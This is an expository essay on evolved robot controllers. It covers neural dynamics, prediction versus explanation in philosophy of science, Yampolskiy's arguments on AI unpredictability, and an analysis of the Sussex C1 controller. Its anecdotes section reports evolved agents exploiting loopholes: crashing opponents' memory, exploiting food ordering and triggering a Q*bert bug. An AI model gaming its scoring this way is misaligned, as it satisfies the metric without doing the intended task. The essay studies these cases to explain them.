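# Unpredictable in advance, explicable afterwards: what analysis of evolved controllers shows

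## How controllers are evolved, and the terms needed to describe them

In evolutionary robotics, a computer search rather than an engineer produces a robot's controller, which is the network, circuit or program that turns sensor readings into actions. The engineer sets a task and a way of scoring performance on it. The search then uses variation and selection, as in biological evolution, to find a controller that scores well. Researchers have used this method since the early 1990s, and the resulting controllers often work in ways their makers did not anticipate. Whether anyone can explain such a controller once it exists is a separate question from whether anyone could have foreseen it.

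Husbands, Harvey and colleagues (1997), in *Artificial Evolution*, describe an example from the University of Sussex. Their robot hung from a gantry, an overhead frame that moved it around a small dark arena, and saw through a camera. On one wall the team fixed a white paper rectangle and a white paper triangle of the same height and base width. The robot's score rose as it approached the triangle, with triple credit close up, and fell if it came near the rectangle. The search started from controllers that could already find a single white target. After about 15 generations it had produced controllers that took the robot to the triangle and ignored the rectangle from all four starting positions.

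The evolved robot's controller could read three circular patches of the camera image, whose size and position the search also set, but it used only two. The robot turned while the two patches gave the same reading and drove straight when they differed. Given where the patches sat and how the network responded over time, this was enough to make the robot lock on to the triangle's sloping edge and drive to it. A programmer would probably have had the robot locate both shapes, work out which was which, and then steer. The scoring formula contained nothing about edges. The wiring diagram shows units and connections but not what happens as the robot turns and the image sweeps across the patches, so it took a separate, detailed analysis to find the strategy.

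### The search, step by step

An evolutionary algorithm is a search that repeatedly varies candidate solutions and keeps those that score best. Each candidate exists as a genotype, a string of symbols that encodes a controller, for example by specifying its units and the connections between them. *Explorations in Evolutionary Robotics* (Cliff, Harvey and Husbands, 1993) gives all the settings for one such search, so its numbers can illustrate the general case. The aim was to get a simulated wheeled robot to reach the middle of a circular room and stay there.

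Evolution began with 60 random genotypes. To evaluate one, the program decoded it into a controller, put the controller in the simulated robot, and let the robot run for 100 time steps from a random position nearer the wall than the centre. The fitness function then gave the run a score, which the evolutionary algorithm used for selection. The robot scored more at each step the closer it was to the centre, and nothing near the wall. A robot that stayed at the exact centre throughout would have scored 100, but every robot had to travel there first, so the practical maximum was between 75 and 85. The program ran each controller eight times and kept only the worst score, because an average or best score can be misleadingly high for a controller that fails from some starting points.

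For selection, the program ranked the 60 genotypes and gave the higher-ranked ones more offspring. The top genotype was expected to contribute to the next generation nearly eight times, compared with an average of once, and was also copied once unchanged. The program produced the other offspring from pairs of parents by crossover, which splices sections of two strings together, followed by mutation, which changes symbols at random (slightly less than one bit per genotype, on average). It then evaluated the new population and repeated the cycle for 100 generations. Other experimenters stop when a candidate reaches a set quality. The Sussex team ran eight populations for each fitness function. Typically, three to five of them improved only moderately on their random starting points, while the rest came close to the maximum.

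The fitness function specifies what the controller should achieve but not how, and this matters most for explanation. The simulated robot had whiskers, bumpers and two light sensors, but the fitness function measured only distance from the centre. It gave no credit for using any sensor, yet controllers that steered by sight evolved. In general, Husbands and colleagues write, there is "no need for any assumptions about means", provided the evaluation covers the behaviour wanted.

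This freedom also means that evolution in simulation can exploit features that exist only in the simulator, so that the controller fails on the real machine. *Evolutionary Robotics* (2015), a review of the field, discusses this problem as the reality gap. A high score doesn't show whether a controller relies on such features, so somebody has to examine the controller, or at least test it elsewhere, to find out.

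### One neuron in numbers

Evolution can work on almost any sort of controller, but neural networks are the usual choice. The gantry robot had a network of a kind peculiar to Sussex, with separate channels for excitation and for veto. Many other evolved agents use the continuous-time recurrent neural network, or CTRNN. It is recurrent because its connections may form loops, and continuous-time because the state of each neuron changes smoothly according to a differential equation:

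τᵢ · dyᵢ/dt = −yᵢ + Σⱼ wⱼᵢ σ(yⱼ + θⱼ) + Iᵢ

Here yᵢ is the state of neuron i, which one can read as the voltage across a nerve cell's membrane, and dyᵢ/dt is the rate at which it changes. The time constant τᵢ sets how slowly the neuron responds. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The output of neuron j is σ(yⱼ + θⱼ), comparable to a firing rate, and the bias θⱼ shifts the level at which that neuron becomes active. The weight wⱼᵢ is the strength of the connection from j to i, positive if it excites and negative if it inhibits. Σⱼ adds up the contributions of all the neurons, including any connection from i back to itself. Iᵢ is external input, usually from a sensor.

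The simulated agent in *Embodiment Enables Non-Predictive Ways of Coping with Self-Caused Sensory Stimuli* (2022) has ten neurons, two of which drive the left and right motors. At most 120 numbers specify the whole controller. The weights and biases range from −5 to 5, and the time constants from 0 to 3.

The simplest case is a single neuron with no connections, a time constant of 1 and a constant input of 2. The equation reduces to dy/dt = −y + 2. Starting from zero, the state climbs quickly at first and then more slowly, reaching 1.26 after one unit of time, 1.73 after two and 1.90 after three. It settles at 2, where the two terms cancel and the rate of change is zero. With a time constant of 3, the climb would take three times as long and end at the same value. If the neuron's bias is −1, its output rises from 0.27 to 0.73 as the state goes from 0 to 2.

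Things get more interesting when the neuron excites itself. Give it a connection to itself of weight 8, a bias of −4 and, to begin with, no input:

dy/dt = −y + 8σ(y − 4)

The state now stops changing at three values: about 0.17, exactly 4, and about 7.83. The middle value is unstable. At 4.1 the self-excitation is 4.2, which is more than the state, so the state rises to 7.83. If the state starts just below 4, it falls to 0.17. The neuron therefore ends up practically off (output 0.02) or practically on (output 0.98), depending on whether its state started below or above 4.

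This small system is enough to introduce the terms researchers use to describe larger ones. A system's state space is the set of all states it could be in. The state space of one neuron is a line, while that of a ten-neuron network has ten dimensions, and the network's activity traces a path through it. An attractor is a state the system settles toward, such as 0.17 or 7.83 here. An attractor can also be a cycle that the system repeats indefinitely, though a CTRNN needs at least two neurons to produce such a cycle.

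Suppose the neuron is off and its input slowly rises. At an input of 1, the lower attractor has moved up to about 1.79, and the state has moved with it. At an input of about 1.07, the lower attractor meets the unstable balance point and both disappear. This is a bifurcation, a qualitative change in a system's attractors when an input or parameter passes a critical value. At an input of 1.2, the only attractor left is near 9.15, so the state climbs to it. If the input then returns to zero, the state settles at 7.83, and the neuron stays on until the input falls below about −1.07, where the upper attractor disappears. A long enough pulse of input therefore leaves a lasting trace, although the neuron has no separate component for memory.

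The critical values come from a formula in Beer (2021), *The Global Structure of Codimension-2 Local Bifurcations in Continuous-Time Recurrent Neural Networks*. A single neuron needs a self-weight above 4 to have two stable states, and with a self-weight of 8, its combined input and bias must lie between −5.07 and −2.93. This kind of map is complete for one neuron, where it has only two dimensions, the self-weight and the combined input and bias. Even with every time constant fixed at 1, the map has six dimensions for two neurons and twelve for three, and some of the three-neuron solutions were too complicated for Beer to print. A full account of everything such networks could do therefore quickly becomes unmanageable. Explaining one evolved network is easier because its weights are known numbers.

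Analysing a robot's controller is even harder than the example suggests, because the robot's actions change what its sensors read next. As the input changes, the network's attractors may shift or vanish before the network has settled into any of them, so an analysis has to follow the network, the body and the surroundings together.

### Evolution compared with gradient training

Engineers train most neural networks today by gradient descent. The program calculates how the error would change if each weight moved slightly, then shifts all the weights a little in the direction that reduces the error. Reinforcement learning uses a reward instead of correct answers to compare with. The system tries actions, and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely, usually also using a gradient. Evolution changes the parameters at random, runs the result, and uses only the score.

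Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied this method to language models with up to eight billion parameters, although until recently most researchers had assumed it was far too wasteful for large networks. In each round they made 30 copies of a model, added random noise to the copies' parameters, scored the copies, and moved the original's parameters by the score-weighted average of the noise. On a puzzle that asks for an arithmetic expression equal to a target number, one three-billion-parameter model improved from 10.0% to 60.5% correct, while the best reinforcement learning run reached 32.5%. The comparison does not entirely favour evolution, however. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) reports that models trained this way lose earlier abilities as training continues.

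The similarities between these methods matter more for explanation than their differences. In each method, people choose the architecture and the scoring measure, and performance determines the parameters. Nobody specifies the mechanism. The makers of a network trained by gradient descent are therefore in much the same position as the makers of an evolved one, because they know how well it scores but still have to find out how it works.

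### Why the parts may not match a designer's parts

Husbands and colleagues point out that people are very good at building complex systems from nearly insulated subsystems with well-defined interactions, but that the task becomes intractable when everything interacts with everything else. Roboticists customarily divided a controller into perception, planning and action. Harvey, Husbands and Cliff (1992), in *Issues in Evolutionary Robotics*, call this functional decomposition and blame it for much of the slow progress of hand-built robots. The main alternative at the time, from Rodney Brooks's group at MIT, divided the controller by behaviour, with each layer running from sensors to motors. Harvey and colleagues saw no need to commit to either scheme, since evolution could settle on one or neither.

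Insulation between parts helps a designer, who has to keep the whole controller in mind, but it does not directly improve the robot's score. If a mutation runs a connection across what an engineer would regard as a boundary, and the robot performs at least as well as before, the connection can stay.

Some evolved controllers do have modules. Bongard (2011), in *Spontaneous Evolution of Structural Modularity in Robot Neural Network Controllers*, got modular wiring without selecting for it. His networks consisted of on-off units, and he selected them for settling on fixed attractors that corresponded to successful behaviour. Nicolay, Roli and Carletti evolved networks to control robots that had to perform two tasks at the same time, where one might expect a division of labour, and found that modules failed to appear under a wide range of conditions. They conclude that the outcome depends on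 the algorithm and on the tasks, which fits both results. One therefore has to examine a given controller to find out whether it has separable parts.

An analyst therefore can't begin by looking for the planner, or for the place where the robot stores its picture of the world. In *Knowledge-based vision and simple visual machines*, Cliff and Noble (1997) found internal representations difficult to identify in evolved vision systems. Someone who only wants a working robot can do without this analysis. Harvey and colleagues said in 1992 that it may be unnecessary to analyse how evolved networks work, so long as one can judge how well they behave.

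## Why hard to predict and hard to explain are different things

People who call an evolved controller unpredictable, or a black box, tend to confuse three questions: which solution the search will find, what a given solution will do in a given situation, and how it does it. An engineer can learn a good deal about what a robot will do by testing it, without any analysis, but the tests won't show how the robot does it. The Sussex team also couldn't have learned from any test, before they ran the search, that it would produce a robot that steers by the edge of a triangle.

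Before an evolutionary search runs, there is no controller to examine, so one can only ask what the search will produce. Once it finishes, the winning genotype is saved in a file and that question is answered, although how the controller will behave in untested situations remains open. To explain how the controller works, an analyst can rerun it, damage it and record from it for as long as necessary.

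Just because one of these questions is hard to answer doesn't mean another is. Even systems much simpler than a robot show this.

### Nothing hidden, and still no forecast

One rule repeatedly replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x). Starting from 0.3, it gives 0.84, then 0.5376, then about 0.9943, then about 0.0225. Anyone with a calculator can follow every step, and nothing in the rule is random.

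Suppose we measure x with an error of 10⁻¹⁰. A single step may shrink the error or stretch it up to fourfold, but on average the error doubles. After 10 steps it is about a thousand times larger, and after 20 steps about a million times. After 33 steps the factor is 2³³, or about 8.6 billion, which would bring the error to 0.86, nearly the whole range of x. From about that point, the forecast is no better than a guess. A measurement a thousand times more accurate would extend the forecast by only ten steps.

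A little trigonometry shows why. Write x as sin²θ for some angle θ. Then

4 sin²θ (1 − sin²θ) = 4 sin²θ cos²θ = sin²(2θ)

so each step doubles the angle, and with it any error in the angle. After n steps the value is sin²(2ⁿθ). This formula jumps straight to the thousandth value, but only for someone who knows the starting angle to about 300 digits. It also gives the long-run statistics: about a fifth of the values fall below 0.1 and another fifth above 0.9. The explanation is complete, then, and it covers even the failure of the forecasts. What nobody can forecast is the particular value at a distant step.

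Gershenson and Heylighen's *How can we think the complex?* describes why a deterministic system can still be unpredictable. Exact laws may fix everything that happens, but an observer can distinguish states only with finite precision. When a system's output feeds back into its input, a difference too small to notice can grow into a large one. A moving robot has many such feedback loops. But feedback can also shrink differences, so that different causes lead to the same outcome, and a good controller often works this way. It was much safer to predict that the gantry robot would end up at the triangle than to predict its exact path.

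Measurement error plays no part in a cellular automaton, which is a grid of cells that each update their state by a fixed rule based on the states around them. Baker's *Emergence and Simulation* uses the best-known one, John Conway's Game of Life, in which every cell is either alive or dead. A living cell survives a step if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. One pattern of five living cells, the glider, reappears every four steps one cell further along the diagonal, so anyone can work out where it will be after a million steps. People learned only by running another five-cell pattern, the R-pentomino, that it keeps changing for 1,103 steps before it settles into still shapes, blinking shapes and departing gliders.

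Mathematicians have proved that no procedure can tell, for every starting pattern in Conway's Game of Life, whether the pattern will eventually die out. The only forecasting method that works for all patterns is to run them. Stephen Wolfram calls this lack of a shortcut computational irreducibility. But any cell's state can be fully explained by the states of that cell and its eight neighbours one step earlier. Often there is also a more useful explanation, such as that a cell came alive because two gliders collided there.

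*Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) uses this kind of case to define an "innocent form of emergence". A large-scale state of a system is weakly emergent if one can derive it from the rules for the small parts and the external conditions, "but only by simulation". In Conway's Game of Life, the R-pentomino's final debris is weakly emergent, but the glider's position after a million steps is not, because one can calculate it directly from the glider's four-step cycle.

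*Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports two objections to weak emergence. Joshua Epstein described it as an attempt to preserve a "mystery gap" between the large scale and the small. Others, including Jessica Wilson, have objected that a definition in terms of what people can derive describes their knowledge rather than the world. If the second objection is right, it weakens Bedau's metaphysics but not the use of the idea here. His definition applies to systems whose rules one could write down and whose behaviour follows from them. Such a system is weakly emergent if there is no shortcut for deriving its behaviour, even when nothing about how it works is hidden.

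### Reliable and unexplained

The opposite combination, a system that is easy to predict but hard to explain, is at least as common in engineering. In *Surprise versus unsurprise*, Ronald and Sipper (2001) imagine an engineer who evolves a robot to clear litter from office floors at night. Tests show that it clears 72% of the items it finds, and the delighted company president is ready to pay for it. The engineer can predict how well the robot will perform the next night accurately enough to sell it, but has only partial descriptions and educated guesses about how its sensors, motors and control program produce that performance.

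Such testing can support quite precise forecasts. If a controller passes 300 trials in a row, and the trials are a fair sample of the conditions it will meet, we can be about 95% confident that it fails less than 1% of the time. The calculation doesn't require knowing how the controller works, but the confidence applies only to the conditions sampled. If the company moves to a building with thick carpets, the 72% may no longer hold, and Ronald and Sipper's engineer cannot work out the new figure. If the president wants the robot to leave bottles alone, the engineer can only evolve it again.

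Ronald and Sipper apply a test for emergence, which they developed with Mathieu Capcarrère, to several examples, including the litter robot. A designer describes a system in one language, such as sensor readings and motor actions. An observer who fully knows the design describes the running system's behavior in another language, such as avoiding obstacles or following walls. The system counts as emergent if the link between the two descriptions isn't obvious to the observer, who is therefore surprised. Because people are easy to surprise, Ronald and Sipper emphasize how long the surprise lasts, meaning how much work it takes to connect the two descriptions.

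In applying the test to neural networks, they describe the surprising behaviour as one that the observer "cannot fully explain, or predict without exact computation". Behaviour can meet one of these conditions without the other. The map above surprises most people when two nearly equal starting values give unrelated results. The surprise fades once they have seen the doubling angle, but they still forecast step 40 as badly as before. Fading surprise is therefore a sign that people can explain the behaviour, but it is little evidence that they can predict it.

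Ronald and Sipper expect evolved robots to keep surprising their designers whenever the designers think hard about them. This may be true of designers who have not analysed how their machines work, but only case-by-case study can show whether the surprise survives a detailed analysis. Ronald and Sipper also describe an evolutionary algorithm that packs goods on a pallet. The time it takes to find a solution varies wildly, but anyone can look at the packing and understand it.

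Philosophers of science call the puzzled engineer's condition epistemic opacity. Paul Humphreys defines a process as epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all the elements of the process that are relevant to knowing its result. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, gives a more practical version, in which the person who has to decide can't survey, in time, the steps from a known input to a known and useful output. Philosophers apply the term most often to computer simulations. The rough idea, as Beisbart (2021) sums it up, is that their workings are difficult to access.

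Humphreys defines opacity relative to a person and a time, so a controller can be opaque when it evolves but not after a year of analysis. Humphreys uses the term essential epistemic opacity for cases where the person's own nature makes it impossible for them ever to know all the relevant elements. San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, argues that opacity in general comes in degrees. This fits the way analysts work, since they usually learn what one group of neurons does before they understand the rest of the network.

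A system without modules can still be explained. The single neuron with a self-weight of 8 has none, yet its two attractors fully explain how it remembers a pulse. Greif, a philosopher at Warsaw University of Technology, quotes Humphreys on transparency as the ability to "decompose the process between model inputs and outputs into modular steps". This definition would settle the question too quickly, because evolved controllers often lack modules and would count as opaque whatever anyone found out about them.

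### Must an explanation have been a possible prediction?

An influential theory of explanation seems to rule out "unpredictable in advance, explicable afterwards". Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, held that to explain an event is to deduce a description of it from general laws together with the conditions that held beforehand. When a mercury thermometer is dipped quickly into hot water, the column first drops a little and then rises quickly. The glass warms first and expands, which gives the mercury more room. Then the heat reaches the mercury, which expands more than glass does. Both the drop and the rise can be deduced from the laws of expansion and the facts about the thermometer.

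Somebody who had made the same deduction before dipping the thermometer would have predicted the result. Hempel and Oppenheim concluded that explanation and prediction have the same logical structure and differ only in what people know at the time. They wrote that an explanation is not fully adequate unless it "could have served as a basis for predicting the phenomenon". Saying that a car overturned because a tyre burst at speed is an incomplete explanation, since plenty of cars with burst tyres stay upright.

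Michael Scriven attacked this thesis in 1959. One of his examples was evolutionary biology. Douglas's *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation* quotes a line saying that the field's calling lies "in the tasks of explanation, not in those of prediction". Another example was paresis, a disease that only syphilis causes. An earlier syphilis infection can explain why a patient has paresis. But only a small share of people with syphilis develop paresis, so anyone who had known about the infection in advance should have predicted that this patient would not.

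Hempel, in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), replied that the infection alone explains too little. Only people who buy a ticket can win the Irish sweepstakes, but nobody would explain a man's winning first prize by saying that he had bought one. Hempel also distinguished the story of evolution from the theory. The story describes how dinosaurs appeared and later died out, but explains neither event. Explaining the extinction would require combining the theory of natural selection with many specific hypotheses about climate, food and competitors. Hypotheses good enough to make the extinction probable would also have supported a forecast of it.

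Both examples are somewhat less convincing once we ask what contrast the explanation is meant to account for. Syphilis explains why this patient has paresis when a neighbour who never had syphilis does not, but it doesn't explain why this patient has it when most other people with syphilis don't. Scriven's verdict seems right for the first contrast and Hempel's for the second. Similarly, an account of how the gantry robot tells a triangle from a rectangle may be complete without explaining why the robot stopped slightly to the left of the target on a particular run.

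Scriven also described cases in which part of the explanation becomes known only through the event itself. A bridge collapses, and investigators rule out excessive load and external damage and find evidence of metal fatigue. They know the fatigue was severe enough to bring the bridge down only because the bridge came down. Hempel accepted this and called such explanations self-evidencing. His example was skin cancer after strong ultraviolet radiation, which most exposed people never develop. When someone does, one may infer that they were unusually sensitive to radiation, and the sensitivity and the exposure together explain the cancer. Nobody could have used this explanation to predict the cancer, because there was no other test for sensitivity. Hempel insisted only that someone who had known about the sensitivity in time could have predicted it.

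With that concession, the thesis doesn't rule out explaining evolved controllers. Nobody knows an evolved network's weights before the search, because they don't exist yet. Afterwards, the weights, the robot's body and the layout of its surroundings together determine what the robot does, apart from noise. Anyone who had somehow had the weights beforehand could have computed the behaviour. An explanation given afterwards can therefore fully meet Hempel's condition, even though nobody was in a position to make the prediction.

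The explanation of why a search found a particular solution can depend on information that nobody had reason to gather beforehand. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes small two-wheeled robots that Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved to approach a light. The textbook solution connects each light sensor to the opposite wheel, so that the robot turns toward the brighter side. Many of the evolved robots spun their way to the light instead. Watson and Ficici later found that a very large part of the space of possible genotypes produces spinning, while the textbook solution needs a delicate balance and occupies a tiny part. Someone who had mapped the space first could have forecast that spinning was likely, but the experimenters had no reason to map it until they had seen the robots spin.

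Hempel was less sure of the converse claim, that every adequate prediction could serve as an explanation, and he left the question open. Small white spots inside the cheeks, known as Koplik spots, are a reliable early sign of measles, but they don't cause the fever. Douglas uses the example of a falling barometer, which lets us predict rain but doesn't explain it. She reports that by the late 1960s most philosophers had abandoned the idea that explanation and prediction mirror each other. Cleland, in *Prediction & explanation in historical natural science*, adds that scientists who study particular past events often accept hypotheses about them without any successful predictions.

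Douglas thinks philosophers overreacted when they dropped prediction from the subject, though she does not want the old thesis back. In her view, a scientific explanation should help people make new predictions, and they should judge its strength by how well it does so. An explanation can meet her requirement, unlike Hempel's, even if the explained event was impossible to foresee, as long as it leads to testable claims about something else.

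### Two arguments about advanced AI

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has argued both that advanced AI is unpredictable and that it is unexplainable. His argument for unpredictability, in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), concerns a superintelligence, which he defines as a system smarter than any person. If a person could accurately predict its decisions, that person could make the same decisions and so would be as smart as the system, which contradicts the definition. Yampolskiy concludes that nobody can precisely and consistently predict what such a system will do, even if they know its goals.

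He accepts that people can predict a good deal at a coarser level. The makers of the chess computer Deep Blue did not know which moves it would choose, but they expected it to try to win, and it won. He also cites Israeli and Goldenfeld, who found that the large-scale behaviour of some cellular automata can be predicted even though there is no shortcut for predicting their detailed behaviour.

The proof has a weak step, because a person might predict the system's decisions by running a copy of it, without becoming any smarter. But even if the proof is sound, it applies only to predicting decisions in advance. Explaining a decision afterwards is easier, because it usually takes less ability to see why a move was good than to find it.

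The argument about explanation is different. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, calls a decision unexplainable if no explanation is both 100% accurate and comprehensible. He imagines a neural network that approves or refuses mortgages based on a hundred facts about the applicant. A list of all hundred facts and all the network's weights would be accurate but too complex to understand. Naming only the two most important facts would be clearer, but it would leave out the other 98, which also contributed and without which the decision might have been different.

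Yampolskiy supports this with a result about compression. A useful explanation has to be shorter than the complete model while keeping everything relevant to the decision. But no method can shorten every string without losing information, because there are 2ᴺ strings of N bits and only 2ᴺ − 1 shorter strings. Random strings are even harder to compress than his argument requires, since fewer than one in 500 can be shortened by ten bits or more.

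This shows that some objects have no short description, but not that a particular controller is one of them. Training and selection don't produce random strings, and only inspection can show how much of a given network an explanation can leave out. If someone varies the other 98 facts across the range found in real applicants, singly and in combination, and the refusal stands every time, then those facts aren't relevant to this refusal and an explanation of it loses nothing by leaving them out. If the refusal ever turns into an approval, Yampolskiy is right about this case.

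His point about length is harder to answer. In principle, one can convert any network into an enormous tree of "if" statements, which a person could read and still not understand. The shortest adequate explanation of a system may be too long for a person to follow. Language models are a serious reason to ask whether large AI systems can be explained by working up from their parts.

A system that is hard to predict isn't necessarily hard to explain. The map x′ = 4x(1 − x) has an entirely accurate one-line explanation, yet its values after many steps remain unpredictable. It is also possible to predict a system's behavior without being able to explain it. A bank could test the mortgage network on thousands of past applications and forecast its approval rate very well without understanding a single decision. Yampolskiy says that the two properties are related but not the same, and *On Controllability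 of AI* (2020) repeats the statement. They are related in at least one practical way, because a good explanation makes new forecasts possible, and someone without one has to rely on tests alone.

In one of Yampolskiy's own examples, a chess program sacrifices its queen and then shows that the move forces checkmate in 12 moves. Players who would never have found the sacrifice can check the proof. The proof explains why the move is good, but not how the program chose it. The program may have searched the whole line of play or recognised a type of position in which such sacrifices tend to work. Finding out which requires looking inside the program.

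### Surprises that inspection cleared up

Lehman and colleagues gathered 32 anecdotes from researchers whose evolving programs had surprised them. One comes from a 1997 class at the University of Texas at Austin, where students entered programs in a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. One entry was an evolved neural network whose output could name squares at enormous distances. It evolved to open with a move extremely far away, which won it many games. The opposing programs expanded their stored boards to include the distant square, ran out of memory, crashed and forfeited.

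In another case, Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune wanted to evolve networks that could learn. They presented food and poison items to simulated agents, and changed which items were edible in each generation, so that every agent would have to learn the difference during its own lifetime. Some networks scored highly, but to the researchers' surprise, these had almost no connections and ignored most of their sensory input, including the information they would need to tell the items apart. Closer analysis showed that food and poison had always alternated. The networks reversed their most recent reward, and so ate every other item. The researchers solved the problem by presenting the items in random order.

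Nobody foresaw either behaviour, but a few sentences can explain both. This is partly because the crucial facts lay outside the networks, in the opponents' use of memory and the order of the items. An investigator who looked only at the weights would have struggled to explain either behaviour.

The collection can't show how often inspection succeeds, because people sent in stories they thought worth telling, and a surprise that nobody could explain makes a poor story. In one case that is only partly explained, an evolved player of the Atari game Q*bert found a sequence of actions after which the game fails to move on to the next level, the platforms blink, and the score climbs toward a million. The researchers could see this happen but did not know why the game behaved that way. A circuit evolved on a chip to tell two tones apart needed a far longer investigation than any of these.

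### Four tests against hindsight

Readers may be suspicious of explanations that come so easily after the event. Lehman and colleagues warn about hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was once one knows it happened. A worse danger for explanation is that a person with enough freedom can make up a plausible story about almost any recording of a network's activity. Yampolskiy mentions experiments on people with split brains, who invent reasons for their actions afterwards and believe them. An analyst can guard against this by testing an explanation in ways that a made-up story would probably fail. Four such tests are particularly useful for controllers, and the alternating networks can illustrate them all.

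An analyst who understands a controller should be able to name parts and signals that do not matter, because it is easy to invent a role for everything. If the alternating networks ignore what the items look like, disguising poison as food should not change their choices. Lesions test similar claims about neurons and connections. A lesion without effect does not prove that the part is irrelevant, because another part may have taken over its function, in which case the behaviour suffers only when both are removed.

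The explanation should also predict the results of interventions that nobody used in building it. If an experimenter feeds an alternating network a false signal, so that it registers punishment instead of reward, its next choice should flip. This result would add little support if the analyst had arrived at the explanation by trying false signals. Hempel's book gives an old example of such a test. Gunners knew from experience that a cannon shoots furthest at an elevation of 45 degrees. Galileo deduced this from his laws of motion. He also deduced from them that shots at elevations equally far above and below 45 degrees have equal ranges, which he thought perhaps nobody had ever observed.

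Predicting where a controller will fail is an especially good test of an explanation, because rival explanations often agree wherever the controller succeeds. As long as food and poison alternate, a network that has learned to recognise food makes the same choices as one that merely alternates between eating and not eating. If equal numbers of both appear in a random order, the alternating network should be right only about half the time. Likewise, the opening move that won so many tic-tac-toe games should be useless against a program that stores a list of occupied squares instead of a picture of the board.

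Finally, someone who understands the mechanism should be able to rebuild the behaviour from the explanation alone. For the alternating networks, a few lines of handwritten code would be enough. Copying all the weights into a second network doesn't count, because it would reproduce the behaviour without explaining anything. The rebuilt version should also make the original's mistakes. Even then, the rebuild shows only that the proposed mechanism can produce the behaviour. The original may produce it in some other way, so the analyst still has to intervene on the original.

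## Sussex robots steered by sight: one behaviour, two mechanisms

Researchers at Sussex evolved controllers for a simulated robot that had to go to the middle of a circular room and stay there, and several scored close to the maximum. *Analysis of Evolved Sensory-Motor Controllers* (Cliff, Husbands and Harvey, 1992) analyses the two best, C1 and C2, which evolved in separate populations from random genotypes under the same fitness function. Both controllers drive the robot from near the wall to the centre and keep it there, but in quite different ways, and one was much more versatile than the researchers first thought.

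### The room, the eyes and the units

The room had black walls, a white floor and a white ceiling, and was empty except for the robot. Each of the robot's two light sensors measured the average brightness within a cone-shaped view, so its visual input was just two numbers. Part of each genotype set the width of the cones and their angle from the robot's midline, so these were evolved rather than chosen by the team. With 16 options for each, there were 256 possible arrangements.

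The rest of the genotype specified the network. Every network had six input units for touch, two for light, and four output units. It also started with one or two hidden units, which connect to neither sensors nor motors. Each wheel had two output units, and the difference between their outputs set the wheel's speed to one of five levels, from full reverse to full forward.

A unit in these networks adds up its excitatory inputs, adds a little random noise, halves the total and passes on the result, up to a maximum of 1. If the inputs add up to more than 0.75, the unit also sends a veto along any inhibitory connections it has. With inputs of 1.0 and 0.6, for example, it puts out about 0.8 and also sends its vetoes. A veto cuts the receiving unit's excitatory output to zero, although that unit can still veto others. Every connection had the same strength and delay, so within the network the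 search could change only the number of hidden units and which units connected to which.

The search used the settings described earlier. At each time step, a robot at distance r from the centre scored exp(−s·r²), where the constant s sets how quickly the score falls toward the wall. The robot started every trial at least two-thirds of the way from the centre to the wall.

### How C1 finds the centre

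C1's wiring diagram has 15 units and many crossing connections, and Cliff and colleagues say it is not at all clear from the diagram how the network works. They also expected little from equations, because sharp thresholds and random noise make it difficult or impossible to derive a formula for the whole network. They instead took their method from neuroethology, the study of how nervous systems produce animals' behaviour.

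They first removed unit 0 and every connection leading to it, because the unit sends no output and so has no effect. Such leftovers are common in evolved networks because a part that helped a robot's ancestors can persist after later changes have made it useless. The team then ran the robot and recorded the activity of every unit, the light at each eye, the wheel speeds and the robot's position and heading. This let them remove the units that stayed quiet and those that dealt only with collisions. Cliff, Harvey and Husbands (1993), in *General visual robot controller networks via artificial evolution*, add that one has to run the network again after a deletion to check that it performs as before.

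Eleven units remained, and three of them were input units for touch sensors. C1 steers entirely by sight and turns away from a wall before its whiskers reach it, so these units no longer received touch signals. Mutations had connected them to the visual pathway, where they acted as hidden units. The labels were therefore very misleading, since the most important unit in the network, unit 2, was labelled as the input for the front right whisker.

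The recordings were still hard to interpret because noise in every unit obscured the relations between units. In simulation, the team could switch off this internal noise and replay the run, which biologists cannot do with an animal. C1 performed about as well without the noise, and its path now showed distinct phases: a tight curve, a wider curve in the opposite direction, and a spin at the centre. The team then redrew the network, ignoring the original division into input, hidden and output units, and could explain each phase.

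Light reaching one of the eye units excites unit 2, which vetoes unit 12. The table shows the resulting wheel speeds. Each speed is one unit's output minus another's, and 1 is full speed forward.

| Phase | Light at the eyes | Unit 2 | Left wheel | Right wheel | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First approach | fairly strong | active | 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 | 0 − 0 = 0 | tight turn |
| Changeover | weak, as the robot faces the wall | silent | 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | tight turn the other way |
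| Second approach | strong again | active | 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 | 1 − 0 = 1 | wide curve to the centre |
| Spin | weak, as walls fill the view | silent | 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | turns on the spot |

At first only unit 11 drives a wheel, so the robot turns until it faces the dark wall. The light drops, unit 2 switches off, and unit 12 comes on and excites units 13 and 14. This swings the robot back toward the light, and unit 2 vetoes unit 12 again. Unit 14 then switches off too, but unit 13 stays on because it excites itself, much like the single self-exciting neuron described earlier. Its lasting activity is the only difference between the first approach and the second, and it turns a tight curve into a wide one. At the centre the light drops again and stays low, so unit 12 reaches full output and the wheels turn in opposite directions.

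The centre is dark because of the room's dimensions. The room had a radius of 20 units and walls 15 units high. From the centre, the wall takes up about 40° vertically, which is nearly all of C1's 45° cone. When the robot has its back to one wall and faces across the room, the opposite wall takes up only about 22°, and white floor and ceiling fill the rest of the cone. C1's eyes point just 6° to either side of straight ahead, so both get roughly the same view.

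The analysis also explains the slight drift in C1's spin, which looks like a flaw. The drift occurs because a small group of units occasionally silences unit 11 for a moment. The light is practically the same throughout a fairly large zone around the centre, so the robot cannot detect the exact middle, where the score is highest. Drifting gives it a better chance of passing over the middle than spinning on one spot at the edge of the zone. If it drifts out of the zone, the light rises and the second approach resumes.

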